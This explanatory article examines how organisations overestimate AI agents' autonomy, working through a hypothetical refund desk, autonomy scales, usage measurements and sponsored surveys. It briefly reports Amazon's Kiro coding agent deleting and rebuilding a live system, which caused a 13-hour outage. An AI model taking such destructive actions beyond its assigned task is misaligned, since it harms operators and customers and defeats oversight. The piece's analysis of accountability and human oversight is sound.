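# When organisations overestimate AI autonomy: accountability and human oversight

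## How organisations hand work to AI, and who answers for it

For most of the history of office software, a person made each decision and a program recorded it or carried it out. Many organisations now also give work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that choose their own next step, and people check a shrinking share of what those systems do. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier.

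An organisation that drops a check on an AI system is acting on a belief, which may well be right, about how much the system can do unaided. It overestimates the system's autonomy when it believes the system needs less human work, checking or accountability than it does in that setting. (Autonomy here means how far a system works through its steps without a person directing or approving each one, and does not imply a will of its own.) An organisation that makes this error may keep too few staff or grant permissions it later regrets, and may discover after a mistake that nobody knows who should answer for it.

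### From drafting to acting

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. If an employee asks one to write a reply to a customer, the result is a draft, and nothing happens until the employee reads it and presses send. An AI agent is an AI system that can also act through tools, which are connections to other software that let it do things like search a database, change a customer's record or send a payment. The model requests an action, the surrounding software runs the request and returns the result, and the model uses it to make the next request. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

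*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. When AI only drafts a message, the employee who sends it already acts as a check, but an organisation that uses an agent has to add one deliberately.

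Researchers have not agreed on exactly what counts as an agent. Staufer and colleagues set a threshold for their index rather than choose between existing definitions. Among other things, a system must be able to make at least three tool calls in a row without help, work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, and change things in the world outside the conversation. They add that words such as "choose" are shorthand for computation and imply no intention. The same caution applies when people say an agent "decided" a refund. They also cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but warn that such figures are prone to hype.

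By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models manage tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such a figure measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need, not how long an agent can run unattended or whether it can do a whole job. Results are weaker on tasks that a computer cannot mark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on real tasks from the research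 group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months.

### A refund desk and the people around it

A retailer might use an AI agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked or a coat does not fit, and asks for a refund. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the request against the returns policy and proposes to pay or refuse. A member of staff approves or changes the proposal before the payment system moves any money.

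The retailer bought this agent from a software company. The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI system, and the retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. The employee who checks the proposals supervises the agent day to day. The customer is the person affected. They had no say in the choice of system and may not know that one is involved, since most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

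Agent developers often build on another company's model. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A firm that sells refund agents to retailers probably rents its model from one of these companies, and a change to that model can alter how the refund agent behaves even if the firm and the retailer have changed nothing.

In the older legal idea of agency, one person authorises another to act on their behalf, as a shop owner might authorise a buyer to order stock. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares AI agents with this arrangement and notes an important difference, which is that a third party, the developer, defines the agent's scope and capabilities. The retailer in the example grants the authority to settle refunds, but the system's abilities and faults come largely from someone else.

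### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" interchangeably, which does little harm in simple cases, where one person or firm is all three. A person or firm is responsible for something, in the sense used here, if they deserve praise or blame for it. They are accountable if they have to explain it and answer for it to someone with a right to ask, such as a board, a regulator or a customer. They are liable if they legally have to pay for it.

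Suppose the developer's tests show that a new version of the refund agent sometimes mistakes the order date for the delivery date. The developer's managers want to keep to their schedule, so they release the update and tell nobody. Over the next week the agent proposes to refuse refunds to forty customers who returned their goods in time. The reviewers see case summaries with the wrong date and approve the refusals.

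The developer is mainly to blame, because its managers knew of the fault and kept quiet. The retailer's director of customer service is accountable and has to explain the refusals to the board and to customers, though the director did nothing worse than trust a supplier. The retailer is liable to the customers for their money because they bought from it. It may try to recover its losses from the developer, but whether it succeeds will depend on their contract and on local law. The reviewers deserve little or no blame, but they are the easiest people to blame because each of the forty approvals has a reviewer's name on it.

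Small changes to the facts can shift the blame. If the developer had warned the retailer and a manager there had released the update anyway, most of the blame would pass to that manager, but the retailer would still owe the customers their money.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Help Net Security that regulators and courts have been consistent that deploying an agent does not transfer accountability, so "the vendor is never the answer". That fits the forty refusals if it means who must answer to the customer, but it would be wrong about blame, most of which lies with the vendor. Inside the organisation, Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the use of the agent accountable for the outcome, and the chief information security officer accountable for what the agent can reach, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it.

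*The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives a less confident account of the law, arguing that a legal system developed around human operators has yet to answer the questions of oversight, accountability and control that agents raise. The two views are compatible, since it may be fairly settled that a deployer must answer for its agent but still unclear how developers, deployers and users should share the loss.

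Guidance for deployers tries to deal with the uncertainty in advance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents, warns that accountability becomes diffuse when several actors are involved in an agent. It recommends writing down beforehand who has which duties, both inside the organisation and between the organisation and its vendors. This would not have prevented the faulty update, but a contract that obliged the developer to report known faults would have made its silence a breach and might have discouraged it.

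### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role while an automated system works. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, as the refund reviewers do now. A human on the loop watches the system act without waiting for approval and can step in, as a supervisor would if they followed a live list of the retailer's payments and could cancel one or switch the agent off. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves or watches the work as it happens, although somebody may check the records afterwards. An audit can uncover a wrongly refused refund and lead the retailer to pay it, but the customer will have gone without the money until then.

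IMDA makes finer distinctions, with four levels of human involvement. These levels come from the first version of its framework, from January 2026. IMDA issued an update in May, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

| Level in IMDA's framework | What the person does | The refund desk at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step | A reviewer approves each look-up as well as each decision |
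| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent works out a proposal alone, and a reviewer approves it before money moves |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | The agent settles small refunds alone, and a reviewer approves those above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit later | The agent settles every request, and staff look through the records afterwards |

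The retailer's present arrangement matches "agent and human collaborate". Under the arrangement in the row below it, a person would be involved in large refunds but not small ones. Calling that whole system "human in the loop" can mislead, because if most refunds are small, the agent would settle most of them without anyone checking.

The developer can provide some of the checking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces a model that can fill in online forms and update customer records, says that when a user does not reply, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on consequential decisions. This is useful, but the model still judges which decisions are consequential. A retailer that wants a person to approve every payment would do better to have its payment software block any payment that a person has not approved.

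Checking everything takes a lot of work. The retailer's 10,000 requests come to about 480 each working day, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale.

### The proposal to remove the reviewers

An executive at the retailer now proposes removing the reviewers and letting the agent pay or refuse refunds on its own. The executive argues that the team costs money, slows refunds down and seldom changes a proposal, and that agents elsewhere are finishing a week's work at a time. Each point has some merit. But the reviewers would make few corrections whether the agent was nearly always right or they had stopped looking closely. And a model's record on programming tasks is weak evidence of how well it applies one shop's returns policy.

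The retailer has four decisions that it can make separately, although the executive presents them as a question about staff.

1. How many people to keep. Even if nobody approves refunds any more, someone has to deal with complaints and with the cases the agent cannot handle, and someone has to know the work well enough to take it back if the agent fails.
2. What the agent may do alone. The retailer could let it pay but not refuse, for example, because a wrong payment costs the retailer money while a wrong refusal costs the customer. IMDA suggests keeping human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.
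3. Who reviews it, and with what in front of them. The reviewers who approved the forty refusals had only a summary that carried the agent's mistake. With the courier's delivery record beside it, they could have caught the error.
4. Who answers for mistakes. At present a member of staff approves every refund. If that step goes and the retailer names no one else, a refused customer who complains may find that no one at the company made the decision or has the job of explaining it.

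## What autonomy means and how much AI systems have

An executive who calls the refund agent autonomous could mean that it works without step-by-step direction or approval, which is operational autonomy. The executive could also mean that the agent can pay people. This is granted authority, the actions that a system's permissions and technical connections let it take without further approval. Some listeners will think instead of what philosophers call moral autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by principles one accepts, which is the usual ground for holding someone responsible.

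Operational autonomy and granted authority often rise together, so people tend to treat them as one thing. Removing the reviewers would increase both, because the approval step limits both. But letting the agent correct customers' addresses without asking would mostly add authority. Neither change would bring the agent closer to moral autonomy.

### A drafter, a script and a spam filter

Suppose the retailer's lawyers use one of the strongest models to draft supplier contracts, and the model cannot send, sign or file anything. It has almost no granted authority, but it may still work alone for a long time. In the experiment behind *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents wrote research papers in five separate runs. They worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before the first draft without getting research advice from a person or asking for permission. The person in charge only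 set up access to the model and opened the terminal. The agents had considerable operational autonomy, but they produced only a manuscript for people to read.

A payroll script a few lines long that pays every account on a list each Friday has a great deal of authority and no intelligence. Nobody approves the payments as it runs, but a programmer set out every step beforehand, so whether it has much operational autonomy depends on what counts as direction. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) discuss a similar case, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, and they count its autonomy as high. On either view, the danger in the payroll script comes from its authority, because it will pay any account that a fraudster gets onto the list.

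A retailer's spam filter sorts every incoming message without approval, so its operational autonomy is about as high as it can be for one narrow task. Its authority seems tiny, because it can only move messages to another folder, but the consequences depend on whether staff check that folder. If someone looks through it once a week, a refund request that lands there waits a few days. If nobody ever looks, the request has in effect been refused, and there is no record of a refusal.

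A system's capability does not determine its autonomy. As Feng and colleagues point out, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one can do a simple task on its own.

### The argument that "autonomous" hides human decisions

Hardly anyone would blame a spam filter for its mistakes, but people are more likely to blame the refund agent, because it writes to customers in fluent sentences and apologises for delays. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that confusion about AI autonomy does practical harm. Computer scientists call a system autonomous when it carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Moral philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant use the same word for a rational agent's capacity to act on principles it has thought about and endorsed. Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI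 system has that capacity. Treating a system that is autonomous in the first sense as autonomous in the second is what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, which credits a thing with a property that things of its kind cannot have, as if one number could be heavier than another.

If a company reports after a failure that its system "behaved autonomously", the phrase sounds like an explanation, and people may stop asking questions. Yet people chose the system's objectives, set its permissions and authorised its use. In the case of the forty customers whose refunds the retailer wrongly refused, it would be true, in the engineers' sense, to say that the agent autonomously misread the delivery dates, but this would leave out the managers who released the faulty update and the retailer's choice of what to show its reviewers. Medsker and Virmani want any incident report that mentions autonomous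 behaviour to specify the human decisions that set the system's permissions.

Medsker and Virmani's clearest example is Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity and that the airline was not responsible for its wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Their example of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fits less well. In December 2025 Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a cost-reporting service. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than they should have had. Medsker and Virmani see the category mistake in that response, but Amazon did point to a human decision about granting authority. It left out other human decisions, such as exempting the agent from a two-person approval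 rule that applied to engineers.

The philosophical claim that crediting a machine with moral autonomy is a category mistake is also stronger than the argument needs. If the trouble is only that no *current* system has moral autonomy, a future one might, and crediting a machine with it would be an ordinary false belief. Whether a machine could ever bear responsibility is a separate dispute. The practical point requires only that today's systems cannot answer for what they do. A company could obscure its own decisions just as well by calling a system "unpredictable", which makes no moral claim.

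Medsker and Virmani also write that a system's apparent decisions always come from objectives and constraints that people chose. That is true of what a system is permitted to do, but less clearly true of how it behaves, since they say elsewhere that agents' actions emerge from training data, design and live inputs in ways no one person fully controls. For example, nobody chose to make the refund agent confuse two dates, although people decided to release it in that state.

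### Scales, and where the refund agent sits on them

Engineers have built scales to measure a system's operational autonomy, as distinct from moral autonomy, since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, puts their scale at the start of a long line of work that includes the car industry's levels of driving automation.

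At level 1 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the person does all the work. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and can ignore the person.

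Feng and colleagues use five levels for AI agents and define each by the role left to the user:

1. An *operator* makes the plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when called on.
2. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit what it produces and can take over at any time.
3. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences when the agent asks for them, but the agent leads and there may be no way to take over from it.
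4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature, for example on a consequential action.
5. An *observer* can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels of autonomy with an agent that has the same model and tools each time and is always asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. When the user is a collaborator, they edit the agent's plan and might do the data analysis themselves. When the user is an approver, they see the plan but the agent does not ask for comments, and it stops only for things like a missing password or a final check on the report's format. Because the agent's abilities are the same in every version, Feng and colleagues conclude that its level of autonomy is a decision for its designers and not a by-product of capability.

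Other scales tie the two more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, describes one whose top level requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight or control, and notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues' scale, by contrast, places an unchecked spam filter near the top. A supplier that advertises "level 5 autonomy" therefore tells customers little unless it names the scale.

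Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues made a deeper objection in 2013. They argued that autonomy is not one quantity, so no single ladder can rank systems by it. They distinguished a system's ability to manage by itself from its freedom from outside control, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. The refund agent is a good test of this objection because its work has several parts. The table shows the desk as it runs today, with reviewers in place.

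| Part of the work | What people do | Sheridan and Verplank's level | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the returns policy | Managers write it | 1: the person does the work | Operator |
| Finding the order and its delivery date | A reviewer sees the result in a summary | 7: the computer acts, then informs | Observer |
| Settling the refund | A reviewer approves or changes the proposal | 5: the computer acts if the person approves | Approver, or collaborator when the reviewer changes it |

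This case supports the objection. If the retailer had to give the agent one level, it would probably choose 5, based on the payment. But the forty wrong refusals began with the delivery date, at a step where no person took part. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens partly addressed this problem by rating different kinds of work separately, so that a system could be highly automated in gathering information but much less so in making decisions.

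Feng and colleagues' scale also fits the refund desk poorly, because they define the user as whoever makes the initial request. That is the customer, who cannot approve anything, read the logs or switch the agent off. The reviewer can do all three but did not ask for the refund. A scale built around one user suits a person with an assistant better than a business that uses an agent to deal with the public.

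An agent may also operate at a higher level of autonomy than the policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that this happens when people approve the agent's actions as a formality. If the refund reviewers approve every proposal without checking it, the desk is closer to Sheridan and Verplank's level 7 than to level 5. The paper proposes asking for evidence that approval works, including how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

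*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI in chemistry, proposes adding numbers to the levels. One is the mandatory human-intervention rate,

R_H = N_gate / N_decision,

where N_gate is the number of points at which a person must step in and N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. Suppose that each refund involves three consequential decisions, namely which order the message is about, whether the goods came back in time and whether to pay. The reviewer's approval is the only mandatory gate, so R_H is one third. A manager who thinks that only the payment is consequential would get a rate of 1 for the same desk. The rate also counts a gate in full whether or not the person standing at it is paying attention.

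Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by experiment. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as observer-level. If it falls short, the tester allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. This measures the least human involvement the agent needs to do well enough. That is not quite autonomy as they defined it, because a designer can make an agent ask for approvals it does not need. The measure may be more useful to the retailer, though it still depends on the success rate the retailer chooses.

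### What Anthropic measured

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much autonomy people give agents in everyday use, drawing on millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, its coding agent, where it can follow a session from start to finish. The other is the interface through which other businesses build products on Claude, where Anthropic can see individual tool calls but cannot reliably join them into sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

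Anthropic first measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. One possible reason Anthropic gives for the fall is that the number of users doubled in about six weeks. Time is only a rough guide to autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner without being supervised any more closely.

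Experience changed how people supervised Claude Code. At the time, it asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching the work, ready to intervene, instead of approving every step.

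That may be right, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And a person who has turned off approvals has few ways to stop a mistake other than interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the same figures as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. About 91% of their turns still ran without interruption, and the data cannot show whether anyone was watching.

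Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' products. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. The 73% is better treated as an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none and rarely made the opposite error. However, Anthropic cannot see reviews that take place later in a customer's own software.

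Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. A refund agent that wrote to every customer with the outcome would do that 10,000 times a month. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, and no other industry made up more than a few percent, so the average is a poor guide to how often a refund agent's actions are irreversible.

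### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from these findings that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. One reason it gives is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users were catching up with abilities the models already had. It also cites usage among its own staff, where Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Finally, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half of the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

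The comparison with METR is weak evidence of an overhang, as Anthropic partly concedes. METR's figure counts human working time, so a model that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would show no overhang. A 50% success rate is also far below what a retailer would accept for refunds. The smooth curve is better evidence, although a changing mix of users could also have smoothed it.

How much autonomy a model can handle also depends on the task, even within one company. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

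AI agents may well be able to handle more autonomy than programmers give them, because programmers can run a piece of code and see whether it works. Checking is harder in fields such as law, medicine and finance, and Anthropic leaves open whether they will follow the same path. A retailer could give its refund agent too much autonomy even if most users give their agents too little.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the study covers only one company's models, that Claude did the classifying, and that the data come from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* partly addresses the concern about a company studying itself. It describes outside groups that analysed roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and may publish results inconvenient for Anthropic. However, these conversations were also all with Claude.

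### Newer measurements

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows the division of work in more detail, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This supports Bradshaw and colleagues, because a single figure for Claude Code's autonomy would average over two very different divisions of labour. Each instruction from the user led to about 10 actions on average, with about five for users the classifier rated as novices in the subject and 12 for experts. The people best able to check the work therefore also delegated more of it at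 a time.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, which makes the February figures hard to extend. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses the prompts. On most paid plans the default is now an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made the change partly because its experiment found the check far better than people at catching dangerous commands. The change increases the agent's operational autonomy for users who had approved every action by hand, but reduces its granted authority for those who had bypassed the prompts,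 because the check now blocks some of its actions.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenAI's data on Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. They found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. They caution that tool use is an imperfect sign of acting independently, since some tool calls belong to ordinary conversations. OpenAI's summary of the research, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), adds that by May, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request for work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. That figure includes requests the agent did not complete.

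The heaviest users inside OpenAI ran several agents for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day. That averages more than two and a half agents working around the clock, which is more than one person could follow closely. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, because its staff know the tools unusually well and have no usage limits.

Elsewhere people still step in often. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of software work on two financial platforms, reports an average of 2.9 human interventions per request. The median was two, which suggests that a minority of requests needed many more than the rest.

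Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for evidence of autonomy in business spending data from the company Ramp. Kharazian reasoned that if agents were working around the clock without people, AI use would spread more evenly across the week. But Sunday's share of the tokens (units of text that models process) used by businesses fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

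The weekday pattern is evidence against the idea that businesses have handed most of their AI work to agents that run continuously. But as a reader pointed out in a comment on the article, it cannot show how much people supervise the AI, because the work itself tends to arrive on weekdays. If most of the retailer's customers write in on weekdays, a refund agent would be busiest then even if it had no reviewers.

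## What it is to overestimate an AI system's autonomy

Spending data can suggest how much people supervise AI, but not whether they supervise it enough. That depends on whether the people in charge are right about how much human work, checking and accountability a system needs where they use it. An organisation can underestimate these needs by making any of four errors. It may overestimate the system's unaided reliability, which is how often the system gets a task right in its real setting when no person corrects it. It may overlook the human work that the result depends on. It may treat the system as something that can answer for its own acts. And it may overestimate how well it knows what the system does.

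An organisation can give a system a lot of authority without making any of these errors. The retailer might know that, without reviewers, its refund agent would settle 600 requests a month wrongly, compare that with the cost of employing the reviewers, and remove them anyway. That could be a bad decision, and unfair to the customers, but the retailer would not have overestimated the agent.

### The dashboard and the 400 corrections

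The retailer's dashboard shows that 98% of refund decisions are correct, and the executive who wants to remove the reviewers cites that figure. On 10,000 requests a month, it means 9,800 right decisions and 200 wrong ones. (A wrong refund here means any wrong decision, whether the retailer paid when it should have refused or refused when it should have paid.)

The dashboard counts the decisions that reached customers, and those had already passed the reviewers. During the month the reviewers corrected 400 of the agent's proposals before release. So the agent had proposed 600 wrong decisions, of which the reviewers caught 400 and missed 200. Its unaided reliability is

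(9,800 − 400) / 10,000 = 94%.

| In one month | With reviewers | Without reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong proposals from the agent | 600 | 600 |
| Corrections before release | 400 | 0 |
| Wrong refunds | 200 | 600 |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 98% | 94% |

Customers notice wrong decisions, and the share of those triples from 2% to 6% when accuracy falls from 98% to 94%. An executive who mistook the 98% for the agent's own score would expect 200 wrong refunds a month with or without reviewers, but without them there would be 600.

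The executive is correct that the reviewers seldom change a proposal. They change 4%, or about 19 each working day, but those changes remove two-thirds of the agent's mistakes.

The calculation assumes that each of the 400 changes turned a wrong decision into a right one. If 50 of them had instead overruled a correct proposal, the agent would have been right 9,500 times and its unaided reliability would be 95%. The calculation also assumes that the retailer knows which of its released decisions were wrong. If it learns of a wrong refusal only when the customer complains, some customers will give up and the dashboard will count their refusals as correct, making both percentages too high. Finally, the calculation assumes that nothing else changes when the reviewers leave. If customers discovered an excuse that the agent always accepted, and no reviewer was there to notice, there could be more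 than 600 wrong refunds.

A score of 94% is not necessarily bad. If the staff had made 700 mistakes a month before the retailer bought the agent, the agent alone would be an improvement on the old refund desk. But the relevant comparison for the executive's proposal is with the agent and the reviewers together, who make a third as many mistakes as the agent would alone.

### How the errors come apart

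The executive overlooked the reviewers' work and so overrated the agent's reliability. The two errors often occur together, but either can happen alone. For example, an executive who took the 98% from the developer's tests on tidy sample requests would overrate the agent without overlooking anyone's work.

Conversely, an executive can measure an agent's reliability correctly but overlook the people it depends on. Suppose the executive knows about the 94% and plans for 600 wrong refunds a month, but has forgotten the warehouse staff who record the condition of returned goods and the manager who rewrites the agent's instructions whenever the returns policy changes. If the retailer cuts those jobs too, the agent will work from poor information and its reliability will drop below 94%.

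The agent cannot answer for its acts, however accurate it is. If it were right 99.9% of the time, ten customers a month would still get a wrong decision, and the retailer would still owe each of them an explanation from someone with the authority to correct it. The agent could write an apology, but it could not pay compensation from its own money or lose its job. Few organisations say outright that a program can answer for itself, as Air Canada did about its chatbot. More often they act as though it could, by removing the person who approved each decision and naming nobody else to take responsibility.

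An organisation that overestimates how well it can see what a system does is wrong about its evidence, and may also be wrong about the system. The retailer's director of customer service may think the dashboard shows the agent's performance, when it shows the combined performance of the agent and the reviewers. A director with no dashboard might still guess 94% and be right. The main harm of this error is that it lets the other errors persist, because a director who knew the dashboard left out the reviewers' corrections could count them.

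### What leaders say about unsupervised AI

Organisations rarely publish what their managers believe about a particular system, so most evidence of these beliefs comes from surveys. Companies with a commercial interest in the results pay for many of these surveys.

In November 2026, the research firm Vanson Bourne published results from a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, the share who said that the AI their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or can finish whole processes with no human approval, ranged from 54% for tools that write text or code to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. Vanson Bourne did the work for Avanade, a consultancy that helps large companies adopt AI. Avanade's chief executive, Chris Howarth,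 cited the results in complaining that most organisations use AI "to improve a business model that AI should be replacing". Companies hire consultants for that kind of project, so Avanade has a commercial interest in his conclusion.

The figure was much lower in HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI*, which draws on 505 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Only 7% said AI operates with high autonomy in their critical workflows. Another 20% reported partial autonomy in some processes, and 19% said people and AI share control of multi-step work. The remaining 54% used AI for recommendations or to automate defined tasks with human oversight. HFS Research, an analyst firm, produced the report with Altimetrik, which sells engineering services for AI projects. A low figure suits both firms, because HFS Research presents the 7% as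 a frontier "where compounding advantage begins" and says the other companies need to redesign how they work to reach it.

An older survey by TeamViewer, which sells remote-access software to IT departments, compared the views of executives and IT decision-makers. ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them*, which appears to date from late 2024 and gives no sample size, reports that more than six in ten executives said they would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight. Four in ten IT decision-makers said the same, and only three in ten of those in the UK. TeamViewer promoted the survey as a sign that the benefits of AI were becoming evident, so it had some interest in finding enthusiasm, but that would not explain why executives were so much keener than IT staff.

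ITPro suggests that executives may be confident partly because they do not understand the technology. It cites research by Pegasystems, a maker of business automation software, in which nearly all business leaders claimed a good understanding of AI but two-thirds could not pick out an accurate description of generative AI. This is plausible, but the gap could also arise if IT staff were too cautious or were thinking of who would have to repair the damage.

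### What leaders say they can see

Two questions in Illumio's October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers bear directly on whether organisations overestimate how much they can see of their AI systems. Of the respondents, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, while 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% must therefore have claimed visibility without being able to see and audit every action. Help Net Security also reports that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

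Illumio has a reason to publicise that gap. According to Security MEA's *Illumio Redefines Breach Containment for the AI Era*, it sells software that limits how far an intruder can move through a company's network, and now markets it as protection against AI-driven attacks. Its questions also made some gap likely, since fewer people will say yes to a stricter one. Still, the same people answered both questions, and after an incident an organisation needs the record of every action. The retailer could not have traced the forty wrong refusals if it could see that its agent had read the order database but not which delivery date the agent had used.

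Other surveys on visibility found even less of it, and their sponsors also sell security software. Rubrik, a data-security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that only 23% claimed full visibility into the agents in their organisations. Rubrik's researchers think even this is probably an overestimate. SailPoint, which sells software that controls access to company systems, surveyed 353 IT professionals with security duties. According to TechRadar's *Love and hate*, nearly half of IT teams did not fully know what their agents were accessing each day.

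Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* covers what seems to be the same SailPoint survey. It reports that 71% of the IT professionals surveyed described the IT team as well informed about what data agents can reach, while 47% said the same of compliance staff and 34% of executives. The respondents may be flattering their own department, but IT staff set up the agents and issue their credentials, so it would be surprising if executives knew more. At the retailer, the person proposing to remove the reviewers probably knows the least about what they do.

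An organisation can also have complete logs and still not know why a system made a decision. Only 18% of the executives in HFS Research's survey said their leaders and teams could clearly see how AI reaches its decisions. Yet 53% named human-in-the-loop processes as a way they build trust in AI. HFS Research overstates this result by calling these processes their primary mechanism, because executives could choose three answers.

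### Why the surveys disagree

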